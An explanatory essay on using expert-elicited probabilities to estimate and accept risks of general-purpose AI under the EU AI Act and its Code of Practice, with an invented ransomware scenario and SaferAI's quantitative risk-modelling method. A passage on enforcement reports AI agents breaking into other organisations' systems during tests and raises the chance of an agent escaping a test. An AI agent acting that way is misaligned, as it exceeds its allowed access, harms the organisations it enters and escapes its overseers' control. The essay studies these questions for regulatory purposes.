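# Whether expert-elicited probabilities can justify regulatory decisions about the risks of general-purpose AI

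## What an expert-elicited probability is and why AI regulation might need one

Expert elicitation means asking specialists for numerical estimates of how likely an event is, or how large some quantity is, when the available records are too limited to provide an answer. Organisers collect these judgements by a set procedure, and the resulting figure for the chance of an event is an elicited probability. The nuclear power industry commonly uses the method, and conservation biologists use it for threatened species. Expert judgement also informs the assessments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

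Expert elicitation now matters for regulating artificial intelligence (AI). General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can do many different tasks, and the EU's AI Act places special duties on the companies that provide the most advanced ones. A provider can show compliance by following the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 (the Code), which requires it to estimate how probable and how severe large-scale harms from its model are. These include cyberattacks, biological weapons, harmful manipulation of people and the loss of human control over an AI system. Most of these harms have too few past cases, or none, to calculate a probability from. Whether an expert's estimate can be used instead depends on what the duty to estimate legally requires and on whether the estimate is good enough to justify releasing a model.

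### Probability as a count and as a degree of belief

The statement "this attack has a 2% chance of success" can be read in two quite different ways. One is as a frequency, meaning that two in every hundred attacks of this type succeeded. Alan Hájek's *Interpretations of Probability* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2002) gives the simplest version of this view, in which the probability of an attribute in a finite group is the share of the group that has it. Anyone with the same records can redo the count, which is a large part of this reading's appeal to regulators.

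The frequency reading works poorly for events that happen once or not at all. A coin tossed once has a frequency of heads of either 0 or 1, however fair it is, and a coin never tossed has no frequency. A presidential election in a given year never repeats. A frequency also depends on which group one counts in, which philosophers call the reference class problem. Hájek gives the example of his own chance of living to 80, which differs according to whether one counts him among men, non-smokers or philosophy professors. An analyst who wants the frequency of successful cyberattacks with a new AI model must likewise choose between counting all past attacks, attacks by similar criminals and attacks with the help of older models. These groups may well give different numbers, and the analyst cannot tell from the records alone which one is right, so even a count involves some judgement.

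On the other reading, 2% is a degree of belief, meaning how confident a particular person is that the attack will succeed. The mathematicians Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti tied this idea to betting. A person's degree of belief is 2% if she regards two cents as a fair price, to buy or to sell, for a bet that pays one euro if the event happens. This definition gives single events a probability and puts some constraints on the numbers. Suppose she thinks there is a 2% chance that a gang's next victim will be a hospital, a 3% chance that it will be a bank, and only a 4% chance that it will be one or the other. An opponent can sell her the two separate bets for five cents and buy the combined bet from her for four. Whatever happens, the payouts cancel and she loses a cent. Philosophers call a set of beliefs coherent if no set of bets can guarantee a loss in this way, which is the case when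 the beliefs obey the laws of probability.

Coherence is a weak test, because a person can be coherent and still hold, with great confidence, beliefs that everyone else would think absurd. A regulator would also want experts to be calibrated, so that events to which they give 10% happen about one time in ten. Ramsey used the example of yellow toadstools, where the best degree of belief that one is unwholesome equals the proportion that are. Finding that proportion requires testing many toadstools. Calibration therefore depends on counting outcomes, which is not possible for the novel harms.

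### Chance variation and lack of knowledge

Risk analysts separate two sources of uncertainty that a single percentage can easily blur. Aleatoric uncertainty is chance variation, such as which face of a die will land upward. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge, such as not knowing what is on the faces. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) combines them in the example of a six-sided die with a star on one face, nothing on two others, and three faces the observer has not seen. One of the three visible faces has a star, so 1/3 is a reasonable estimate of the probability of rolling one. The degree to which the evidence positively supports a star is 1/6, since only one of the six faces certainly has one. The degree to which a star remains possible is 4/6, since only two faces rule it out.

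Lohn, who works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that a single probability cannot show how much evidence an expert has. He would therefore also ask how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against it. The three answers move together when evidence is plentiful. Lohn thinks this is nearly the case for ordinary cyber intrusions, which are common enough for statistics, while ignorance dominates for the new existential risks from AI. An expert who gives a 25% probability of an AI catastrophe could have evidence weighing 25% for and 75% against, with no remaining ignorance. Another could give the same figure with hardly any evidence either way (0.1% for and 0.3% against) and assign the remaining 99.6% to ignorance. The ratio of evidence for to evidence against is the same, but a policymaker would surely want to know which expert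 gave the figure.

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the EU on risks in the food chain, took a different approach. In *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues (2018) prefer probability as the measure of uncertainty and argue that assessors can give a subjective probability for any well-defined question. They argue that verbal labels are ambiguous and tend to carry value judgements that assessors should not make. Many decisions also depend on comparing quantities, such as a dose with a harmful dose, and so need numbers. If assessors cannot quantify a source of uncertainty, they must describe it alongside the probability, which then holds only under stated assumptions.

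I would not want to overstate the gap.

Lohn keeps the probability and adds a measure of the strength of evidence, but he concedes that experts may find this no easier to state accurately than likelihood. His methods also depend heavily on assumptions. Suppose two experts are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. If the rest of each expert's confidence is ignorance, the combined support for catastrophe is 32%. If the rest is confidence that no catastrophe will occur, a standard rule gives about 4%. Both camps want a figure and an honest account of what the experts do not know, but they disagree about the mathematical form of that account.

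### Why AI harms leave little to count

Some of the difficulty is that the harms are rare. Suppose that no terrorist carries out a certain type of biological attack for thirty years. A yearly chance of 10% then looks very unlikely, since it would produce thirty years without an attack only about 4% of the time. But a yearly chance of 1% would do so about 74% of the time. The record can therefore suggest that the risk is below some level, but not how far below, and even a small chance of a catastrophe may matter a great deal.

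AI adds its own difficulty because the cause of harm keeps changing. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, a paper from the research organisation SaferAI, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) judged reports of AI incidents too scarce for robust statistics and added that incidents with existing models may reveal little about the next one. Attackers, defenders and models all change at once, so it is hard to attribute a rise in successful attacks to any particular level of AI capability. As incidents accumulate, the scarcity may ease for common harms such as fraud or ransomware. It will ease much less for unreleased models, and providers have to estimate a model's risk before releasing it.

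In other fields, the usual response is to ask experts. The *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014), published in EFSA's journal, treats expert judgement as necessary where empirical evidence is limited, but warns that unaided judgement is often biased. People anchor on the first number they hear, defer to the group and are overconfident.

Elicitation procedures try to limit those biases. A typical one is the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), described by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*. The organisers first recruit a varied group of experts and brief them on questions that specify the time, the place and the units. Each expert then privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess, in that order, because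 people who start with a best guess tend to stay close to it. The experts see one another's answers and discuss them with a facilitator to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, but they do not have to agree. Everyone then gives a second private estimate, and the organisers combine these by a mathematical rule, often an average. There is evidence for asking several people, as *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) found that pooled judgements almost always outperformed those of individuals.

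### An invented scenario

An example makes the parts easier to see. Everything in it, including every figure, is invented. A provider is about to release a model that writes software well, and it wants to know how much damage criminals could do by using the model to break into company networks and demand a ransom. Following the same general pattern as Murray and colleagues, the provider multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success:

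- 20 criminal groups × 5 attempts a year each = 100 attempts a year
- 100 attempts × 2% chance of success = 2 successes a year
- 2 successes × EUR 50 million = EUR 100 million a year

The 2% can itself be calculated by multiplying the probabilities of separate steps. If a group has a 20% chance of getting into the network, a 50% chance of gaining control once inside, and a 20% chance of then locking enough data to force a payment, its chance of completing all three steps is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 2%. Each later probability assumes the earlier steps succeeded. Splitting an accident or attack into steps like this is the core of probabilistic risk assessment, the engineering method used in many nuclear safety studies.

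Analysts can estimate some inputs to a risk assessment from historical data. Other inputs concern what will change once the AI model is available, and for those they have to ask experts.

| Input | Invented value | What an analyst could count | What experts must judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 20 | Groups that police and security firms observed in earlier years | How many newcomers the model would attract |
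| Attempts per group per year | 5 | Recorded attacks by known groups | How much faster groups could work |
| Chance of success | 2% | Past successes as a share of known attempts | How far the model helps at each step, and how well defences hold |
| Damage per success | EUR 50 million | Ransoms, lost business and repair costs | Whether help from the model would raise the damage |

Figures based on counting past cases are less certain than they look. Failed attacks often go unreported, so the number of attempts used to calculate a success rate is usually a guess. For example, Murray and colleagues estimated that ransomware criminals without AI have a 50% chance of getting malicious code to run on a small company's systems, but they gave a range from 20% to 90% and warned that the source material was weak. Baseline estimates therefore also depend on judgement, though past cases constrain them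 more than they constrain forecasts of what a new model will change.

The example also shows two kinds of uncertainty, both of which a provider omits if it reports only "EUR 100 million". The first is chance variation, which expertise cannot remove. Even if the 2% is exactly right and attempts succeed or fail independently, the number of successes would vary from year to year. About 13% of years would have none, and about 5% would have five or more, with damage of at least EUR 250 million. The second is uncertainty about the success rate itself. If the experts cannot say whether it is nearer 0.5% or 8%, the expected damage could be anywhere between EUR 25 million and EUR 400 million a year, and better evidence could narrow that range.

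Multiplying the inputs also hides connections between them. If the model doubled the success rate to 4% and nothing else changed, the expected damage would double to EUR 200 million. But a higher success rate would probably attract more criminals, and with 30 groups instead of 20, the expected damage would be EUR 300 million.

### Estimating a risk and accepting it

Even if everyone agreed on an estimate of EUR 100 million a year, the provider would still have to decide whether to release the model. In risk estimation, a provider states how probable and how severe a harm is. In risk acceptance, which comes later, it decides whether that risk is low enough to proceed. The Code treats the two steps in separate measures, and there are good precedents for separating them. According to Benford and colleagues, scientific assessors at EFSA describe the uncertainty, and decision-makers determine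 what it means for the decision. Hemming and colleagues likewise limit elicitation to questions of fact, not value judgements.

Experts on ransomware have no special authority on how much damage a society should tolerate, or on whether a model's benefits to its users make up for the losses of people who never chose to use it. Even the size of a risk doesn't determine whether it is acceptable. Two successful attacks a year at EUR 50 million each have the same expected cost as a 1% yearly chance of a single EUR 10 billion disaster, but many people would tolerate only the first.

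A provider or regulator can connect the two steps with a threshold, a level of risk fixed in advance. In American aviation, for example, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours, which Murray and colleagues convert to one in 114,155 aircraft years. The EUR 100 million covers one scenario, but the decision concerns the whole model. To apply such a threshold, an AI provider would therefore need to add the risks from other attackers, other targets and other types of harm, including those that nobody thought to model.

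An estimate can be useful even if it falls well short of that. If a safeguard halves the chance of getting into the network, the expected damage in the example also halves, whether the starting figure was EUR 100 million or EUR 300 million. A provider could therefore use the calculation to choose between safeguards even if it had little confidence in the total.

People who accept all of this still disagree about what an elicited probability can justify. Supporters of quantitative risk modelling, including Murray and colleagues, argue that careful elicitation gives figures good enough to compare with a threshold and so to support a decision on release. Critics argue that for unprecedented harms the figures rest on too little evidence to justify public policy, however careful the procedure. Others think providers should make these estimates and take them into account, but should use firmer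 evidence, chiefly tests of what a model can do, to decide which safeguards it needs and whether it goes ahead.

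## What the EU AI Act and the Code of Practice require of a risk estimate

A provider operating in the EU can use expert probabilities to meet its legal duty to estimate a risk. If it follows the Code of Practice, it must take the estimate into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, but for the most serious kinds of harm it cannot base that decision on the estimate alone. The rules on the quality of the estimate are much looser, because the Code requires "state-of-the-art" methods without naming any.

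### The duty in the Act itself

Among providers of general-purpose models, the AI Act places the heaviest duties on those whose models have "systemic risk". Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk is one specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society, and be able to spread at scale. Article 55(1) requires providers to test their models with protocols that reflect the state of the art, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against cyberattack.

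Because the Act defines risk by probability as well as severity, a provider that considers only how severe a harm would be has not assessed a risk in the Act's sense. The Act does not specify whether the probability must be a number or come from a count of past events. But the words "reasonably foreseeable" cover harms that have never happened. A rule that accepted only counts would be hard to reconcile with those words, because providers could not assess such harms.

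The definition of systemic risk also narrows what a provider has to estimate. Criminals used ransomware long before chatbots existed, so the ordinary rate of attacks is not specific to the most advanced models. The provider arguably has to estimate only the risk that those models add, and past records contain the least information about it.

Article 55(1) makes model evaluation a separate duty, so a provider that ran no tests would be in breach even if it had an excellent expert panel.

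### Who has to follow the Code

The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, available on the European Commission's website, is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that it is an adequate way to show compliance. Only its Safety and Security chapter deals with systemic risk. Twenty-one companies have signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Meta is not on the list, and xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

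A company that signs the Code gains some legal certainty but no immunity. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) states in its objectives that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. A signatory could therefore present its estimate in an approved format and still fall short of Article 55 if the work behind it was careless.

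A provider that does not sign the Code must show compliance by "alternative adequate means". xAI, for example, must do this for transparency and copyright. Such a provider still has to assess probability and severity, because the Act's definition of risk includes both, but it need not follow the Code's steps. In principle it could try to justify a release mainly with expert probabilities, which the Code prevents signatories from doing for the most serious risks, though this would be hard to do successfully. According to *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a report from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the Code also informs the Commission's assessment of these alternatives.

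### How a signatory may estimate a risk

Under the Code's measures, signatories identify an AI model's systemic risks and write risk scenarios describing the steps from the model to a specific harm. Next, they gather information and test the model, then model and estimate the risk.

Measure 3.1 covers information that does not come from studying the model itself. Its suggested methods include, in no ranked order, expert interviews and panels, literature reviews, historical incident data and forecasts of general trends. An expert's estimate of how often ransomware attacks succeed without AI fits this measure easily. An estimate of how much a new model would raise that rate fits less well because it depends on the model. The measures on analysing risk do not name expert judgement as a source for such an estimate, so a signatory has to defend it under the general rules on modelling and estimation.

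Measure 3.3 requires signatories to build on their risk scenarios with modelling methods that are at least state of the art. Splitting the ransomware attack in the invented scenario above into entry, control and encryption, and asking experts for the probability of each step, would qualify. A careful written analysis without probabilities might also qualify.

Measure 3.4 requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of harm. Here too, their methods must be at least state of the art, and they must use what they learned from identifying the risk, analysing it and recording serious incidents. The result can be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative. The table shows the invented ransomware estimate in four permitted formats. The experts' best guess was a 2% success rate over 100 attempts a year, with a range from 0.5% to 8%.

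| Format | The invented estimate | What a reader cannot recover from it |
|---|---|---|
| Qualitative score | "Moderate" | The probability, the damage, and how the provider combined them |
| Qualitative matrix | "Probability: likely; impact: high" | How often "likely" means, and how much "high" costs |
| Quantitative matrix | 0.5–8% per attempt × EUR 50 million per success | Which rates in the range the experts found most plausible |
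| Probability distribution | In a year, about 13% for no success, 54% for one or two, 27% for three or four, 5% for five or more | How unsure the experts were about the 2% behind these figures |

The Code does not require signatories to give a number, so critics of elicited probabilities cannot fault it for forcing false precision. A verbal rating still depends on expert judgement, because somebody at the company has to decide that a risk is "moderate", usually with less procedure than a formal panel would follow.

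Lawyers normally interpret EU rules by their wording, context and purpose. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI) takes the same approach to a different part of the Code. All three methods favour the use of expert probabilities under Measure 3.4. Its wording leaves the source of an estimate open. Its context includes Measure 3.1, which lists expert panels and whose results signatories must take into account. On purpose, signatories are to interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks, under recital (i) of the Code, and many of these risks have no past events to count.

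Measure 1.1 requires signatories to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. (A risk tier is a level, defined mainly by what a model can do, that triggers stated safeguards.) The measure expressly permits probability distributions, surveys and aggregate forecasts for these timelines. Measure 3.4 does not mention surveys or forecasts, and a lawyer who wanted to exclude expert probabilities would probably cite this difference to argue that the drafters may not have wanted them there.

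This argument is weak, because Measure 3.4 accepts a bare "moderate" and it would be odd if it rejected a figure of 2% from a well-run panel. But the two tasks do differ, because people who forecast capabilities can build up a track record. Anyone can check after a year whether a model reached the next tier as forecast, whereas a panel that estimates the chance of an engineered pandemic may never learn whether it was right.

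### What counts as state of the art

Whether a given panel is good enough depends mostly on the requirement for state-of-the-art methods, which is also the least settled requirement. Neither Measure 3.3 nor 3.4 names a method that qualifies. Under recital (a), signatories will often need methods that are at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. An elicited probability could hardly do that, because even an estimate of 0.01% leaves the harm possible.

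The phrase could refer to what leading providers do. If most of them rate risks in words, a verbal rating would pass, and the standard would rise only when the companies chose to raise it. It could instead refer to the best published research, in which case detailed quantitative models like that of Murray and colleagues might become the minimum. Or it could include the practices of older fields with long experience of running expert panels, such as food safety and nuclear engineering. Recital (f) leaves room for all three readings, since it says that work to find the most effective methods is unfinished and allows for innovations that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently.

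Measure 3.4 seems to set separate requirements for how a provider estimates a risk and how it reports the result. It requires advanced methods but accepts even the crudest formats. On this reading, a provider could run a structured panel and then report "moderate". A provider that informally asked three employees and reported "2.4%" would not meet the method requirement, despite its precise figure. This reading fits the text well, but the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, has not confirmed it.

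A regulator also needs comparable assessments to tell which method is best. GovAI finds that assessments of biological risk are hard to compare because providers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, and the current rules leave them considerable discretion.

The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the Safety and Security chapter asked the AI Office to keep adding guidance in light of new developments. They also recommended regular reviews of the chapter, for example every two years. Their statement appears in the Future of Life Institute's unofficial online copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*.

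### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

Measure 4.1 requires signatories to set measurable risk tiers for each systemic risk, based on the model's capabilities, with at least one tier that the model has not reached. The tiers may also include the model's propensities (what it tends to do), risk estimates and other suitable metrics. A provider might therefore define a tier as "the model breaks into a small company's network unaided in half of our tests" and add "and experts expect attackers who use it to succeed more than 4% of the time", but it could not define the tier by the experts' figure alone.

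The Code lets a signatory use acceptance criteria other than tiers only if tiers do not suit a particular risk. This exception does not cover the four risks that the Code specifies for every signatory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. An elicited probability could therefore be the main criterion only for some other risk, such as a threat to financial markets that a provider had identified itself.

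The estimate still matters in the other cases, because signatories must take into account what they learned from analysing the risk. Suppose a model stays below the tier in every test, but an expert panel gives a high probability of serious harm because hospitals defend their networks badly. The Code has no formula for weighing the test results against the panel's estimate. But showing that the model has not reached a tier is not enough. The signatory must also determine that the risk is acceptable, and it would struggle to do so while ignoring its own experts.

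If a model reaches a risk tier but the expert panel thinks harm is very unlikely, the safeguards attached to that tier still apply, unless the provider made the risk estimate part of the tier's definition in advance.

Capability tiers also do not remove the need to consider probability. Measure 4.1 requires signatories to justify how their tiers ensure that each risk, and the overall systemic risk, is acceptable. A test can show that a model can write working malware, but to decide whether the risk is acceptable, someone must also judge how many criminals would use the model, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do. Experts can supply those judgments, and a provider without them must find some other justification. Overall risk is even harder to judge, because nobody can add a "moderate" risk to a "low" one without knowing what those words stand for.

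Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must take measures such as restricting or withdrawing the model, and it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The same applies if the signatory can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, so a forecast about the next few months can affect a release today.

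### The safety margin

When signatories apply their criteria, they must include a safety margin, an allowance for error. The margin must be appropriate for the risk and account for the limits of the assessment, possible changes in the model and the chance that safeguards fail. The Code's examples include improvements in capability after the assessment, the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" and "under-elicitation". Under-elicitation here means failing to draw out a model's full abilities in testing and is unrelated to expert panels.

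The invented ransomware figures show why the margin matters. If the provider's tiers also required expected damage to stay below EUR 250 million a year, the experts' best guess of a 2% success rate would pass, with expected damage of EUR 100 million. The top of their range, 8%, would fail, with EUR 400 million. The difference is even larger for bad years. The chance of at least EUR 250 million of damage in a year is about 5% at a success rate of 2%, and about 91% at 8%. A provider that compares only the best guess with the limit leaves no margin for its experts' uncertainty.

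A panel's track record would help the provider set the margin. If the panel's earlier success rates had turned out three times too low on average, the provider could correct 2% to 6%, which would raise the estimate to EUR 300 million and put it over the limit. For harms that have never happened, no such record exists. The most sensible reading of the Code is that the missing record is a limitation and calls for a wider margin, but the Code does not specify how much wider, so two careful providers could reach opposite decisions from the same panel's answers. Providers that rely on tests also need a margin, since few of them know how well their test scores predict real attacks.

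Recital (g) also supports caution. It refers to the precautionary principle, especially for systemic risks where scientific data are too scarce or too poor for a complete assessment. EU courts have ruled on what that principle requires, but the only consequence the recital states is that signatories should extrapolate from current trends in adoption and research when they identify risks. The recital is therefore a reason to make estimates where data are thin, since a lack of data does not excuse a provider from considering a risk. It gives much less support for releasing a model on the basis of a low but poorly supported estimate.

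### What the provider must write down

Signatories send the AI Office a Model Report before they release a model. Under Measure 7.2, they must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, describe the safety margin and identify foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. A provider that relied on the 2% success rate would have to disclose, for example, that its justification would fail if criminals learned to use the model much faster than the experts assumed.

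Measure 7.3 also requires signatories to report their estimates, the reasons for them, the results of the risk modelling and the assumptions about how people will use the model. The requirements are far more specific for tests than for expert judgement. Signatories must provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the AI Office asks. No equivalent rule requires them to report who sat on an expert panel, what each member answered or how far they disagreed. The AI Office could still ask for those details, since the measure covers any information relevant to understanding the results. A provider would be taking a risk if it reported only that the median answer of its ten experts was 2% and left out that two of them said 20%.

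### California and New York

Two American states require less of developers than the EU does. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers "foreseeable and material" risks that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must publish how they set and assess capability thresholds for these risks, along with summaries of their assessments. They do not have to state a probability or show that the remaining risk is acceptable. New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version barred developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Whether a risk is unreasonable depends partly on how probable the harm is, so the test would have raised much the same dispute about expert estimates as EU law does. Later amendments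 brought the Act closer to California's disclosure rules.

### Supervision since August 2026

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can require documents under Article 91 of the Act, evaluate models itself under Article 92 and impose fines. In extreme cases it can restrict a model or order its withdrawal or recall. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts will support enforcement, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

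The first formal requests for information went out within the month, after a summer in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had appeared by 26 August and reported that the Commission had used its powers that week. The later date falls on the weekend when Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible, posted about the enforcement on LinkedIn, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

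It is also unclear how many companies had to answer questions about risk. Boursorama reported that the requests went to more than thirty companies and covered safety and copyright. Mondaq gives the figure of thirty for the requests about copyright and training data, and gives no number for the safety requests. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, reports that those with systemic-risk models received extra questions on Article 55. Mondaq lists the safety topics as security, independent external evaluation and monitoring after release, and does not mention how providers estimate probabilities. In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies, and Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) stressed that the requests do not establish any breach.

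etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission is also building secure test environments so that it does not have to rely on providers' statements. These should help it check what a model can do, but will be of little use for checking a panel's estimate of how many criminals would exploit the model.

The summer's break-ins could also affect the estimates, because signatories must take serious incidents into account, including those involving similar models. If a provider's experts had thought it very unlikely that an agent would escape from a test, the provider can now compare that judgement with what happened, and the safety margin should reflect the result.

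The AI Office has taken a position on one aspect of risk acceptance. On 17 July 2026, a taskforce of signatories chaired by the office discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which providers put in their safety frameworks for cases where a competitor has already deployed a potentially unsafe system and they consider advancing their own models in response. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, the office's position was that providers should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

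The choice of baseline can greatly change a risk estimate based on elicited probabilities. Suppose a competitor's model has already doubled the success rate of the invented ransomware gangs from 2% to 4%, and experts expect a new model to raise it to 4.2%. Compared with the competitor's model, the new one adds EUR 10 million of expected damage a year. Compared with a world that has neither model, it adds EUR 110 million. Even if the experts agree on every probability, the provider can choose the smaller number. The Code allows some comparisons with other models, but a signatory that makes one has to show that the reference model meets criteria for being safe.

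No AI Office guidance or Commission-published study devoted to Measures 3.3, 3.4 or 4.1 appears to exist so far. The nearest is *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, an external study in a Commission collection, which proposes combining capability triggers with safety benchmarks. The AI Office's own work has concentrated on testing. It has reported, in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, on the qualifications and independence outside evaluators need, and it has sought expert views on evaluators who work inside companies. Nobody has yet set comparable standards for who sits on an expert panel or how a provider questions its members.

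## The case for relying on expert probabilities

The strongest advocates of expert probabilities begin by criticizing risk tiers, which most leading AI companies rely on. Murray and colleagues, whose method for SaferAI develops the argument in detail, object that a company using tiers measures a source of risk but not the risk itself. Two abilities that each look harmless may be dangerous together. A company that never estimates the harm also cannot tell how much a safeguard reduces it, so it will struggle to show that its safeguards are enough.

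They propose calculating the harm a model could cause, starting from its test scores and using expert estimates for quantities that nobody can count. They intend the method for all four risks that the Code specifies for every signatory, but so far they have tried it in depth only on cyber offence.

### The method in six steps

The team starts by choosing scenarios. For cyber offence, it lists types of attacker, target and attack, which give 560 combinations. It drops the implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence companies. Among the rest, it prefers attacks that have often happened before and that AI would probably make easier.

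Next, the team splits each scenario into the same four kinds of input as the invented ransomware example. How finely to split is a matter of judgement. Narrow questions are easier to answer and easier to match with a test of the model. But two experts may picture different ways of carrying out a narrow step, and the product of their answers can then correspond to an attack that nobody would make. An expert who judges a whole stage also allows, perhaps without noticing, for routes that the analysts never listed.

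The third step is to set a baseline, the risk without AI. The team takes values from police figures, security companies' reports and past cases, and a specialist reviews them. To test whether a reviewer would catch mistakes, the team falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one specialist, along with the reasons given for those three. He objected to all three. The check was clever, but it involved one person and covered inputs for which evidence exists. Quite the same check isn't possible for the effect of a future model, because there is no accepted value to falsify.

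The team then picks an indicator of how capable a model is. In practice this is a benchmark, a standard set of tasks on which anyone can score a model. Murray and colleagues accept that other evidence is more comprehensive, such as trials that compare people working with and without AI help. But those trials are expensive, and their results go out of date when newer models replace the one tested. A benchmark is cheap to run again on each new model, and it remains useful as long as the best models do not already solve nearly all of it.

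Experts supply most of their numbers at the fifth step, which links the indicator to the inputs. For each input, they answer about five versions of the same question. Suppose a model reliably solves a certain benchmark task and everything easier, but usually fails at anything harder. What is the chance that a criminal group with full access to it could write the malware it needs? Under the IDEA protocol, each expert gives a low, a high and a best estimate, and states how confident they are that the true value lies within the range. Their confidence matters because "0.5% to 8%" is a much vaguer claim from someone who is 60% sure of it than from someone who is 95% sure.

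The team first gives the experts some practice at stating probabilities, and skilled forecasters then question the experts' reasoning during the discussion round. One scenario can take up to a month of part-time work.

Finally, a computer combines the answers. Multiplying the best guesses gives too low a figure when the ranges stretch further upwards than downwards. Suppose an expert in the invented scenario thinks a gang will most likely make 5 attempts a year but could make anywhere from 2 to 20. For quantities like this, the team calculates the average as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. Treating 2 and 20 as absolute limits, that is (2 + 20 + 20) ÷ 6, or 7 attempts. Using 7 instead of 5 raises the scenario's expected damage from EUR 100 million to EUR 140 million a year.

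The Monte Carlo simulation picks one expert at random, draws a value for every input from that person's ranges, calculates the total, and repeats the process many thousands of times. Because each run uses only one person's answers, the results preserve the experts' disagreement. If half the panel estimates a 2% success rate and the other half 8%, the totals will tend to cluster around two values, whereas averaging the estimates first would give 5%, a rate that no expert gave.

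The result is a distribution of possible totals. The team hopes to use it to make statements such as "if a model scores above X on this benchmark, we can be 90% confident that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion". The distribution reflects the experts' lack of knowledge but not chance variation, so it cannot by itself give the probability of a single disastrous year.

### A trial with one probability

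The fifth step is the least familiar part of the method, and SaferAI had tried it separately in an earlier pilot. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, took a scenario in which criminals send tailored phishing emails to a large American company in the S&P 500 and then install malware on its systems. They studied only the malware step, asking how much a language model would raise its chance of success. Professional forecasters had already put that chance at 25% without AI.

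The researchers used Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles that lists the time the fastest human team needed for each one, which they used as a measure of difficulty. They chose five puzzles, with times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. Of the twenty experts they invited, seven answered every question in a two-hour online workshop. For each puzzle, the experts had seven and a half minutes to make an estimate, five to discuss it and two and a half to revise it. The researchers later excluded the responses of two experts who had misread the question.

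With the models available at the time, the experts put the chance of success at 30–35%. For a model that could solve even the hardest puzzles, they put it at 40–65%. Because the probabilities of the steps in an attack are multiplied together, a change in one changes expected damage by the same proportion if nothing else changes. Raising the chance of success from 25% to 30–35% therefore increases expected damage by 20–40%, and raising it to 40–65% increases expected damage by 60–160%.

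Murray and colleagues report wide disagreement among the experts as a main finding, and attribute part of it to benchmarks that were not designed to fit a risk model. The format cannot have helped, since the experts had only 15 minutes to judge what a puzzle implies about real crime. They also started from a 25% figure they were given, and may have anchored on it. The pilot shows that security specialists can answer such questions and that their answers mostly rise with task difficulty, but it provides no evidence that the answers are right.

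### Nine cyber scenarios

The full method had its first large trial in December 2025. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine scenarios, from amateurs who divert company invoices to a state that steals missile designs. They approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. Even for that one, each expert had to give 50 estimates per round, one for each of ten inputs at five levels of capability. For the other eight scenarios, the team used language models prompted to act as security experts, and one human specialist checked the models' answers for implausible values.

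The baseline for the ransomware scenario is easy to follow:

- 10 criminal groups × 200 attacks a year each = 2,000 attacks a year
- 2,000 attacks × 6.4% chance of success = 128 successes a year
- 128 successes × about $0.8 million = about $102 million a year

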